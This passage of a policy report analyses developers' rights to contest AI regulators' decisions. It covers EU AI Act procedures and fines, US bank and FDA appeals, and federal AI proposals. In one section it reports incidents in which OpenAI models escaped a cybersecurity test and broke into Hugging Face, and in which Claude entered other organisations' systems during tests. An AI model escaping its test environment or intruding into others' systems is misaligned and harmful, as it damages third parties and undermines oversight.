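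The Commission seems to prefer talks to formal enforcement. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, an official guidance page, calls technical talks the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. The AI Office has only about 125 staff, which gives it another reason to avoid long disputes.

Article 94 of the AI Act gives rights to a developer that disputes a measure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 94*). These rights come from an EU law on product checks, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). The Commission must state the exact grounds for its decision and tell the developer what remedies exist and when they expire. It must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to respond before it acts. In an urgent case, it can act first but must then hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review the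 decision.

The implementing rules also let the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can use this emergency power if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. An EU order could therefore stop sales as suddenly as the US order stopped Fable 5.

A developer could challenge the emergency power itself, whose legality no court has considered. None of Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 mentions interim measures, and the Act authorised the Commission to write rules on how to run evaluations and penalty proceedings. The developer could argue that the Commission used these procedural rules to give itself a new power. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, so the rules only set out how to do it quickly.

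### From preliminary findings to a fine

Before it fines our developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and let it reply. The developer has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages of up to 4,700 characters each. Annexes of evidence don't count towards the limit if they are proportionate. Three weeks is a short time to repeat a complex test, though the developer can ask for an extension.

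This is also when the developer can first see the file. It receives every document the findings mention, with other parties' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, but they are not allowed to show it to the developer. As a result, the engineers who know the model best may never see the evidence that the outside experts are answering. No one on the developer's side can see the internal papers of the Commission or its scientific panel.

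*Article 101* caps the fine at 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher:

maximum fine = max(0.03 × turnover, €15 million)

| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

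The fixed amount therefore affects only companies with turnover below €500 million, and it can take a larger share of their turnover. The fines of up to 7 percent mentioned in some reports on the Act are for banned uses of AI.

The developer can argue that it didn't break the rules, that any breach was neither intentional nor negligent, or that the proposed fine is disproportionate. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the developer made in settlement talks or under a code of practice.

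A fast-growing developer has a reason not to delay, because the maximum fine rises with its sales during the case if the "preceding" year means the year before the decision, as it does in EU competition law. Waiting for the case to expire is also difficult. The Commission has five years from the end of the breach to impose a fine, and each information request restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time in court.

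### What a court could do

The EU's treaties give a company two months to ask the General Court, part of the Court of Justice of the European Union, to annul a decision that binds it. A developer could probably challenge the Commission's rejection of its rebuttal, a designation, a formal demand for access, a market restriction or a fine. It probably couldn't challenge preliminary findings, because the Court of Justice ruled in *IBM v Commission* (1981), a competition case, that such documents only prepare for a decision.

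Suing doesn't suspend the decision. The developer must ask for suspension separately and show that it has a serious case, that it would suffer serious and irreparable harm before judgment, and that its interests outweigh the public's. EU judges rarely treat lost sales as irreparable, because money can usually make up for them. Annulment cases often take years. The developer would probably have replaced the model by then, so overturning a market restriction could be of little use.

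Fines are easier to contest because the Commission usually accepts a bank guarantee instead of payment while the court decides, the same arrangement OpenAI had in Rome. Under Article 101, the Court can also reassess the amount and cancel, reduce or increase it. For the other decisions, judges check only whether the Commission acted lawfully and tend to give it some latitude on technical judgements.

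### Who signed the code of practice

Most large developers had chosen their approach to the Act a year before the Commission could enforce it. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the whole code. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

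Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond what the Act required. xAI said it supported AI safety, but considered the code's copyright rules an overreach and other parts harmful to innovation. It later objected to California's disclosure law on similar subjects. Anthropic signed the code and said it promoted transparency and safety. Google also signed, but warned that the code and the Act could slow AI development in Europe.

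The Commission promised signatories of the code less paperwork and more legal certainty, because it would mainly check whether they followed the code. A company that didn't sign would still have to obey the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* says such a company can show compliance through "alternative adequate means", which the Commission asks it to report. The Commission also warned that these companies could receive more requests for information and access, since officials would know less about their practices.

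When Meta refused to sign the code of practice, it rejected the Commission's preferred method of compliance but did not dispute the Commission's authority. Meta can still argue that the Act requires less than the code does. A signatory can hardly call a measure excessive after promising to carry it out, but it can cite the code if the Commission later asks for more. Signing also counts in a company's favor when the Commission sets a fine. There is no public evidence yet on whether Meta has received more requests from the Commission than the signatories have.

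### The first information requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month, sending its first requests for information probably on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

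Some of the requests asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after launch. Others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office. The Commission didn't name the recipients.

Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information", which raises doubt about whether companies had to answer. According to Mondaq, a company may ignore a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to the model underneath it, and risks a fine only if it answers incorrectly. But for models, Article 91 does not distinguish simple requests from other requests. Under that article, the developer "shall supply" the information, and Article 101 allows a fine for not doing so. The requests therefore look binding despite their title. The title may matter more in court, because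 a developer would find it harder to persuade a judge that a "simple request" was a decision it could challenge.

No developer is known to have tested either point. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in November that the companies she had asked about testing and monitoring had replied, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

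By then she had a more specific concern. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a cybersecurity test and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* cites officials as saying that both companies told the Commission before they told the public.

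Those briefings didn't satisfy the Commission. It wrote to both companies in October, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, and Virkkunen told ECO that it had sent more questions on a Friday, probably 6 November. She wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe, and said the Commission had learned of some from the press. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* says the Commission sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November. The replies are not public.

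### Whether the Act covers a model still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act doesn't cover these incidents, though neither is known to have done so. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, some experts conclude that the incidents fall outside the Act. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, see a similar gap and want to close it.

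A European Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the AI Act during testing, but would apply it if a model escaped and affected the EU market. He said this had happened with Hugging Face.

Each side has a reasonable argument. Developers can say that the exemption would mean little if it ended whenever a test went wrong, since that is when they would most need it. They can also question whether an attack on an American company affected the European market. The Commission can reply that Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from development as well as sale, and that an agent inside another company's network is operating outside the laboratory.

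The outcome could depend on which models were involved. If one of them was already on sale in the EU at the time, its developer would be bound by the obligations in Article 55 regardless of what happened in the test. If none of them was on sale there, the developer would have a much stronger case. ECO reports that the Commission has asked which models they were.

By replying to the questions, the companies have not necessarily given up this defence, just as OpenAI didn't give up its own in Italy.

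### Which rights developers have used

| Right under the Act | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Rebut the presumption of systemic risk | None public, though a developer could have done so confidentially |
| Ask for reassessment | None public |
| Answer an information request | Used by OpenAI, Anthropic and others |
| Object to an outside expert | None known |
| Offer binding commitments | None known |
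| Read the file and answer preliminary findings | Not yet available, because the Commission has issued no findings |
| Ask the EU courts to annul a decision | No case known |

The EU has tested Mythos, but there are no reports that it used its formal power to do so. The gaps in the table don't show that developers accept the Commission's views, because the Commission had made no known decision against any developer. Developers may also have settled disagreements in the confidential talks that the Commission prefers.

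Bloomberg reported on 4 December, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Even if proceedings open, neither company will see the file until the Commission issues preliminary findings, and the Act sets no deadline for those.

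US developers can also benefit from pressure by the US government outside the procedure. Soares reported that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. There is no evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has asked for his help against the AI Act. If the Commission dropped a case after such a threat without explaining why, outsiders could not easily tell whether it had done so because of the developer's legal arguments or the political pressure.

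## How banks and drug makers appeal, and proposals for AI

A developer that wins an argument with officials will probably have to submit its next model to the same people. US banks and drug makers have long been in that position, and both can formally appeal. Their experience gives some idea of whether AI developers would use a right to appeal and what could make it worth having.

### Appealing a bank examiner's finding

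US regulators normally examine each bank once a year and rate its finances and management, using a system called CAMELS. A lower rating can raise the bank's deposit insurance premiums and limit its new business. Unresolved findings can also lead to an enforcement order.

In 1994 Congress told four regulators to let banks and credit unions appeal examiners' findings. *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* explains that the official who hears an appeal must not report, even indirectly, to the official who made the finding (Hill 2015). The regulator must also protect the bank from retaliation. Appeals must be decided quickly, according to the deposit insurer's notice on its appeals office (FDIC).

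Congress copied the system from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest banks. When Hill studied it, an OCC appeal had four steps:

- (i) The bank tried to settle the matter with its examiners.
- (ii) If that failed, it filed a written appeal, approved by its board, naming the standards it thought the examiners had misapplied.
- (iii) It chose who would hear the appeal, either the senior official in charge of its examiners or the OCC's ombudsman, who worked separately from them.
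- (iv) That person aimed to reply in writing within 45 days. The ombudsman also published a summary.

The disputed finding normally stayed in force during the appeal. The ombudsman could suspend it, but generally did so only if obeying it would cause irreparable harm.

Hill interviewed both people who had held the job of ombudsman. Samuel Golden, who served until 2008, usually judged the facts afresh and said he or his staff visited the bank about 95 percent of the time. His successor, Larry Hattix, asked whether the examiners had applied the OCC's standards correctly, and rarely visited. The same difference would matter to a developer disputing a jailbreak finding, because an official who reruns the test is likely to discover any fault in it, while one who only reads the test report is not.

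### Few appeals and fewer wins

Thousands of institutions go through examinations every year, but Hill counted very few appeals:

| Regulator | Appeals decided, 1995 to 2012 |
|---|---|
| OCC | 157 |
| Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) | 63 |
| Federal Reserve | 25, with no data before 2001 |
| National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) | 6 |

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency averages about nine appeals a year, although it supervised 1,783 banks in 2012. Hill found that institutions seldom won their appeals. The National Credit Union Administration's review committee had reversed only one decision in its history, a refusal to reimburse a $5,000 grant.

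A low success rate doesn't prove the appeals were unfair. The examiners may usually have been right, or regulators may have conceded the strongest cases before they reached a formal appeal. Credit unions took 140 disputes to the NCUA's regional offices between 2002 and 2012, far more than reached the committee. Some probably got what they wanted from the regional offices, and others may have given up.

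Credit unions couldn't learn much from earlier cases because the committee did not publish its decisions. In 2012 an inspector general found that the committee kept its records in a cardboard box, which one chair had handed to the next. Hill recommended that every regulator publish its decisions with names removed. AI developers have a similar problem under the confidential US review, because they can't see how officials answered other companies' objections.

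Fear of retaliation is another explanation for the low numbers. Hill cites a credit union's complaint that an examiner had introduced himself as "The Liquidator" and retaliated when it appealed, though an inspector general dismissed the claims, according to the headline of the article she cites. Another credit union alleged that NCUA staff had demanded extra monthly reports because it had complained about an examiner. Two allegations can't show that retaliation is common, but a bank could still fear it because examiners have wide discretion over what to look at next time.

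In *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Lucas Beirne of the law firm Cravath also blames fear of retaliation and a belief that appeals are futile. His firm could earn fees from more appeals, so the OCC's view carries more weight. In February 2026, the OCC said it was concerned that banks might distrust the process or fear damaging their relationship with the agency. But it had not measured that fear, and a confidential survey of banks that considered an appeal and dropped it would be better evidence.

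### Attempts to make bank appeals more independent

Since 2020, the Federal Reserve has sent a bank's first appeal to staff from regional Reserve Banks that had no part in the original decision. These staff do not defer to the examiners, and the bank can then appeal to a second level.

The FDIC was slower to change. ABA Banking Journal (2025), published by the banks' trade association, complained that FDIC appeals went to senior officials, many of whom were directly involved in supervision. It contrasted this with American football, where separate officials review replays. The FDIC finalised changes in early 2026. The OCC has proposed replacing its ombudsman as decision-maker with a three-person board that would look at each case afresh. One seat would go to the chief national bank examiner, so banks that distrust examiners may also distrust the board.

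It is too early to know whether these changes will lead to more appeals. More successful appeals would not necessarily be an improvement, because regulators can also make mistakes on appeal, and those mistakes may harm the public. In 2012 the Federal Reserve's board reversed a finding by its Richmond bank and let Waccamaw Bank count $8.4 million from a share sale as capital. Waccamaw failed anyway, and the Federal Reserve redesigned its appeals process after an inspector general reviewed the failure.

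### How a drug maker appeals

Drug makers depend on their regulator even more than banks do, because they can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company sponsoring a drug can contest a scientific or procedural decision, such as a refusal to approve, through an appeal process the FDA calls formal dispute resolution.

The sponsor must first ask the official who signed the decision to reconsider. If that fails, it can appeal to the next official up, and so on up to the head of the FDA centre responsible for the drug. Each official works from the existing file. A sponsor must take any new data back to the original reviewers, so it can't save its best evidence for a more sympathetic superior. Bank appeals have a similar rule.

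The FDA's goal is to answer at least 90 percent of appeals within 30 days. An official who refuses an appeal should give reasons and say what the company could do to change the decision. The official can also ask for more information or consult outside experts, and a new 30-day period then starts when the information arrives.

Sarepta Therapeutics used the process in 2019, after the FDA refused to approve golodirsen, the company's drug for a muscle-wasting disease, because of the risk of infection and kidney damage. The director of the FDA's Office of New Drugs granted the appeal, and the FDA approved the drug in December, less than four months after refusing it. This case doesn't show how often appeals succeed, and neither do the FDA's annual performance reports, which track whether officials answer on time.

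Appeals of this kind would have been too slow for Fable 5. The Commerce Department's controls on the model lasted 18 days, less time than the FDA allows for one level of appeal. An AI developer whose product is already on sale would need an answer within days, or a way to suspend the order during the appeal.

### Why cooperation can pay, and when it stops paying

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite advised regulators to begin with persuasion, move to warnings and fines if a company resists, and suspend or withdraw its licence only as a last resort. If the company starts to cooperate, regulators should ease off. Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid because they expected persuasion, at the wide base, to settle most cases. They thought persuasion would work better if everyone knew that the regulator could impose severe penalties.

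A simple repeated game with invented numbers shows why. Before each release, a developer either discloses its model's flaws or hides them, and the regulator is either flexible or harsh. Disclosure takes 2 points from the developer, because of delay and embarrassment, and gives the regulator 5. Flexibility takes 2 points from the regulator, because officials may take the blame if something goes wrong, and gives the developer 5.

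If they deal with each other only once, each saves 2 points by not cooperating, and both end up with nothing. If they both cooperate, each gets 3.

Repetition changes the incentives. Suppose each side copies what the other did last time, and a point at the next release is worth 0.8 of a point now. By disclosing, the developer then loses 2 points today and gains 0.8 × 5 = 4 at the next release. By the same calculation, flexibility is worthwhile for the regulator. Cooperation is worthwhile for both as long as a future point is worth at least 0.4 of a present one.

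This depends on the regulator treating honest developers better than dishonest ones. Let p be the chance of flexible treatment after disclosure, and q the chance after concealment. The expected gain from disclosure is 4 × (p − q), which must exceed the cost of 2:

| Regulator | p | q | Expected gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully predictable | 1.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Makes some mistakes | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.8 | +0.8 |
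| Applies a standard the developer can't see | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Always flexible | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Always harsh | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |

A developer has the same reason to hide flaws from a harsh regulator as from a lenient one, because disclosure does not change how either regulator treats the developer. A secret standard has a similar effect, because the developer may disclose one flaw and fix another, then find that officials cared about a third.

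Appeals can help by correcting mistakes. If honest developers avoid a harsh decision with probability p = 0.7 and dishonest ones with probability q = 0.3, disclosure loses the developer 0.4 points on average. An appeal that reversed half of the harsh decisions against honest developers would raise p to 0.85, and disclosure would gain 0.2 points. But if it also reversed half of the harsh decisions against dishonest developers, q would rise to 0.65 and disclosure would lose 1.2 points. An appeal therefore has to separate good cases from bad ones, and the share of appeals that companies win doesn't show whether it does.

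The game leaves out important features of AI. A start-up that expects to sell itself after one release has little reason to care about the next. Officials may also think a single dangerous release could do too much harm for them to start with persuasion and wait to see how the developer responds.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed

OpenAI and Anthropic both published plans for federal rules in June 2026, before the Fable 5 order. OpenAI published its plan on 2 June, the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Anthropic published its plan on 10 June, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

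In its framework, Anthropic (2026) argued that there should ultimately be a way to block or deter models that pose a significant catastrophic risk. It offered lawmakers a choice of limits on that power:

- (i) The agency would have to ask a court to restrict a model. In an emergency, a temporary restriction could come first, but it would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.
- (ii) The agency could act only on listed violations, and not on its own assessment of the risk.
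- (iii) It would have to hold models of equal capability to the same standard, and developers could challenge its measures in a fast court process.

If Congress had adopted the second limit before June, officials could not have restricted Fable 5 based on Amazon's report alone. They would have had to wait until the developer's own risk assessment, or an independent evaluator's, found a significant risk of catastrophic harm. This requirement would protect developers from hasty officials, but it would be a serious weakness if the evaluator were slow or wrong, especially as developers would often choose their own evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that developers might look for lenient evaluators, and suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign some at random.

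The third limit would have let Anthropic ask why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale. Officials could have answered, as they did in June, that less capable models did not pose the same risk. Anthropic says lawmakers can combine its options as they choose, so a law based on the framework might include none of these protections. After the order, Anthropic asked for a process "grounded in technical facts", but its framework doesn't give a developer the right to have a disputed test repeated.

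OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) avoids the question of appeals by giving the evaluator no power to block a release. CAISI would have to test the most capable models before launch and could recommend changes, but the developer would decide. The developer would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could launch without penalty.

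That deadline would prevent an endless review. It would also give CAISI a reason to finish on time even if its tests are incomplete, and a developer a reason to supply information slowly, unless the law pauses the deadline while CAISI waits. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that much of what the plan relies on, including threshold definitions and institutions to carry out assessments, does not yet exist.

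OpenAI's plan would also leave a developer exposed to action by other agencies. CAISI could publish a finding that the developer considers wrong, and the Commerce Department could then use it to justify an export control. The developer's reply would be published, but the developer would have no one to appeal to.

OpenAI's position had shifted by September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules and for governments to set shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane did not propose an appeal process, and its absence would matter much more than under the June plan if a test result could stop development. Grande (2026) reported that on 30 November the leaders of both companies repeated their calls for tighter rules.

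### The FRONTIER Act and California's bills

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for contesting an order. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July with four co-sponsors. Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

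The Secretary could issue a provisional order after a preliminary decision. He would first have to warn the developer and let it fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it with a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to the federal courts in Washington.

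Anthropic had none of these rights in June, except whatever access to the courts it could establish. Even with them, a provisional order could have kept Fable 5 offline for the full 18 days, since such orders can last up to 45. The main benefit would have been a written list of what Anthropic had to do, which might have shortened the talks.

Anthropic could also have argued over the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) excludes information that people can find elsewhere, unless the other source is also a foundation model, so Anthropic couldn't have relied on that exclusion by showing that GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. But the bill counts help with weapons only if that help is not "publicly available", so Anthropic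 could still have argued that rival models make such help publicly available.

Section 8 would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but they could try to avoid it by giving a different reason. In June, Lutnick cited possible use by foreign military intelligence. A court would have to decide whether an order issued for that reason fell under section 8 or remained an ordinary export control.

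The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the last step listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before the new members take office in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Trahan is already rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also require more incident reports, and audits of AI systems that help to build their successors. None of the reported changes concerns the right to contest an order.

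California's legislature passed two bills on AI assessors. According to Lehane, SB 813 would set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards. Neither bill, as he describes it, gives developers a way to appeal. The bills could still help in a dispute, because a developer seeking a second opinion needs an assessor officials will trust.

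The three federal proposals compare as follows:

| | Anthropic's framework | OpenAI's June plan | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can officials stop a model? | Yes, under some options | No | Yes |
| Notice before action | Not specified | Not specified | Yes, unless the danger is too urgent |
| Access to reasons or evidence | Evaluators publish their reviews | Developer publishes the findings and its reply | Order states its basis and the conditions for lifting it |
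| Deadline | Temporary restrictions lapse unless a court upholds them | Fixed time for testing | 45 days, then 90 |
| Independent retest of a disputed finding | No | No | None in the summary |
| Appeal | Fast court review | None | Hearing, then court |

The EU already gives developers notice, reasons and a chance to reply, but it doesn't guarantee an independent retest. In a technical dispute like the one over Fable 5, a retest might be more useful than a hearing, because a judge can't easily tell whether a bypass would work on harder targets.

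### Delay, lawyers and who gets to appeal

A bank must normally obey a regulator's decision while it appeals. Lawmakers could apply the same rule to AI, so that an appeal would not keep a dangerous model on sale. This would partly answer a possible objection to appeal rights, that officials facing an urgent threat have no time for them. Appeals would still take up officials' time. The OCC's ombudsman had two experienced former examiners working on appeals full time, and CAISI is small enough that answering one developer's appeal could delay another's test.

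Appeals may also favour companies that can afford more lawyers. The OCC tried to make its process simple enough for banks to use without a lawyer, but Beirne advises them to hire outside counsel, partly so that someone else makes the awkward arguments to the examiner. The FRONTIER Act would require published safety plans only from companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years, so all of them are wealthy. But section 8 applies to any company that trains a large enough model, including smaller companies that may struggle to pay for a hearing and a court case in Washington. A short standard form and a free technical retest would help these companies more than extra stages of appeal.

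Usually, only the company can appeal. A developer can contest an order it considers too strict, but a hospital that thinks officials have cleared a dangerous model has no similar option. Over time, officials might learn that only strict decisions bring appeals. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary must send Congress every order he issues, but Trahan's summary lists no requirement that he explain a decision not to issue one.
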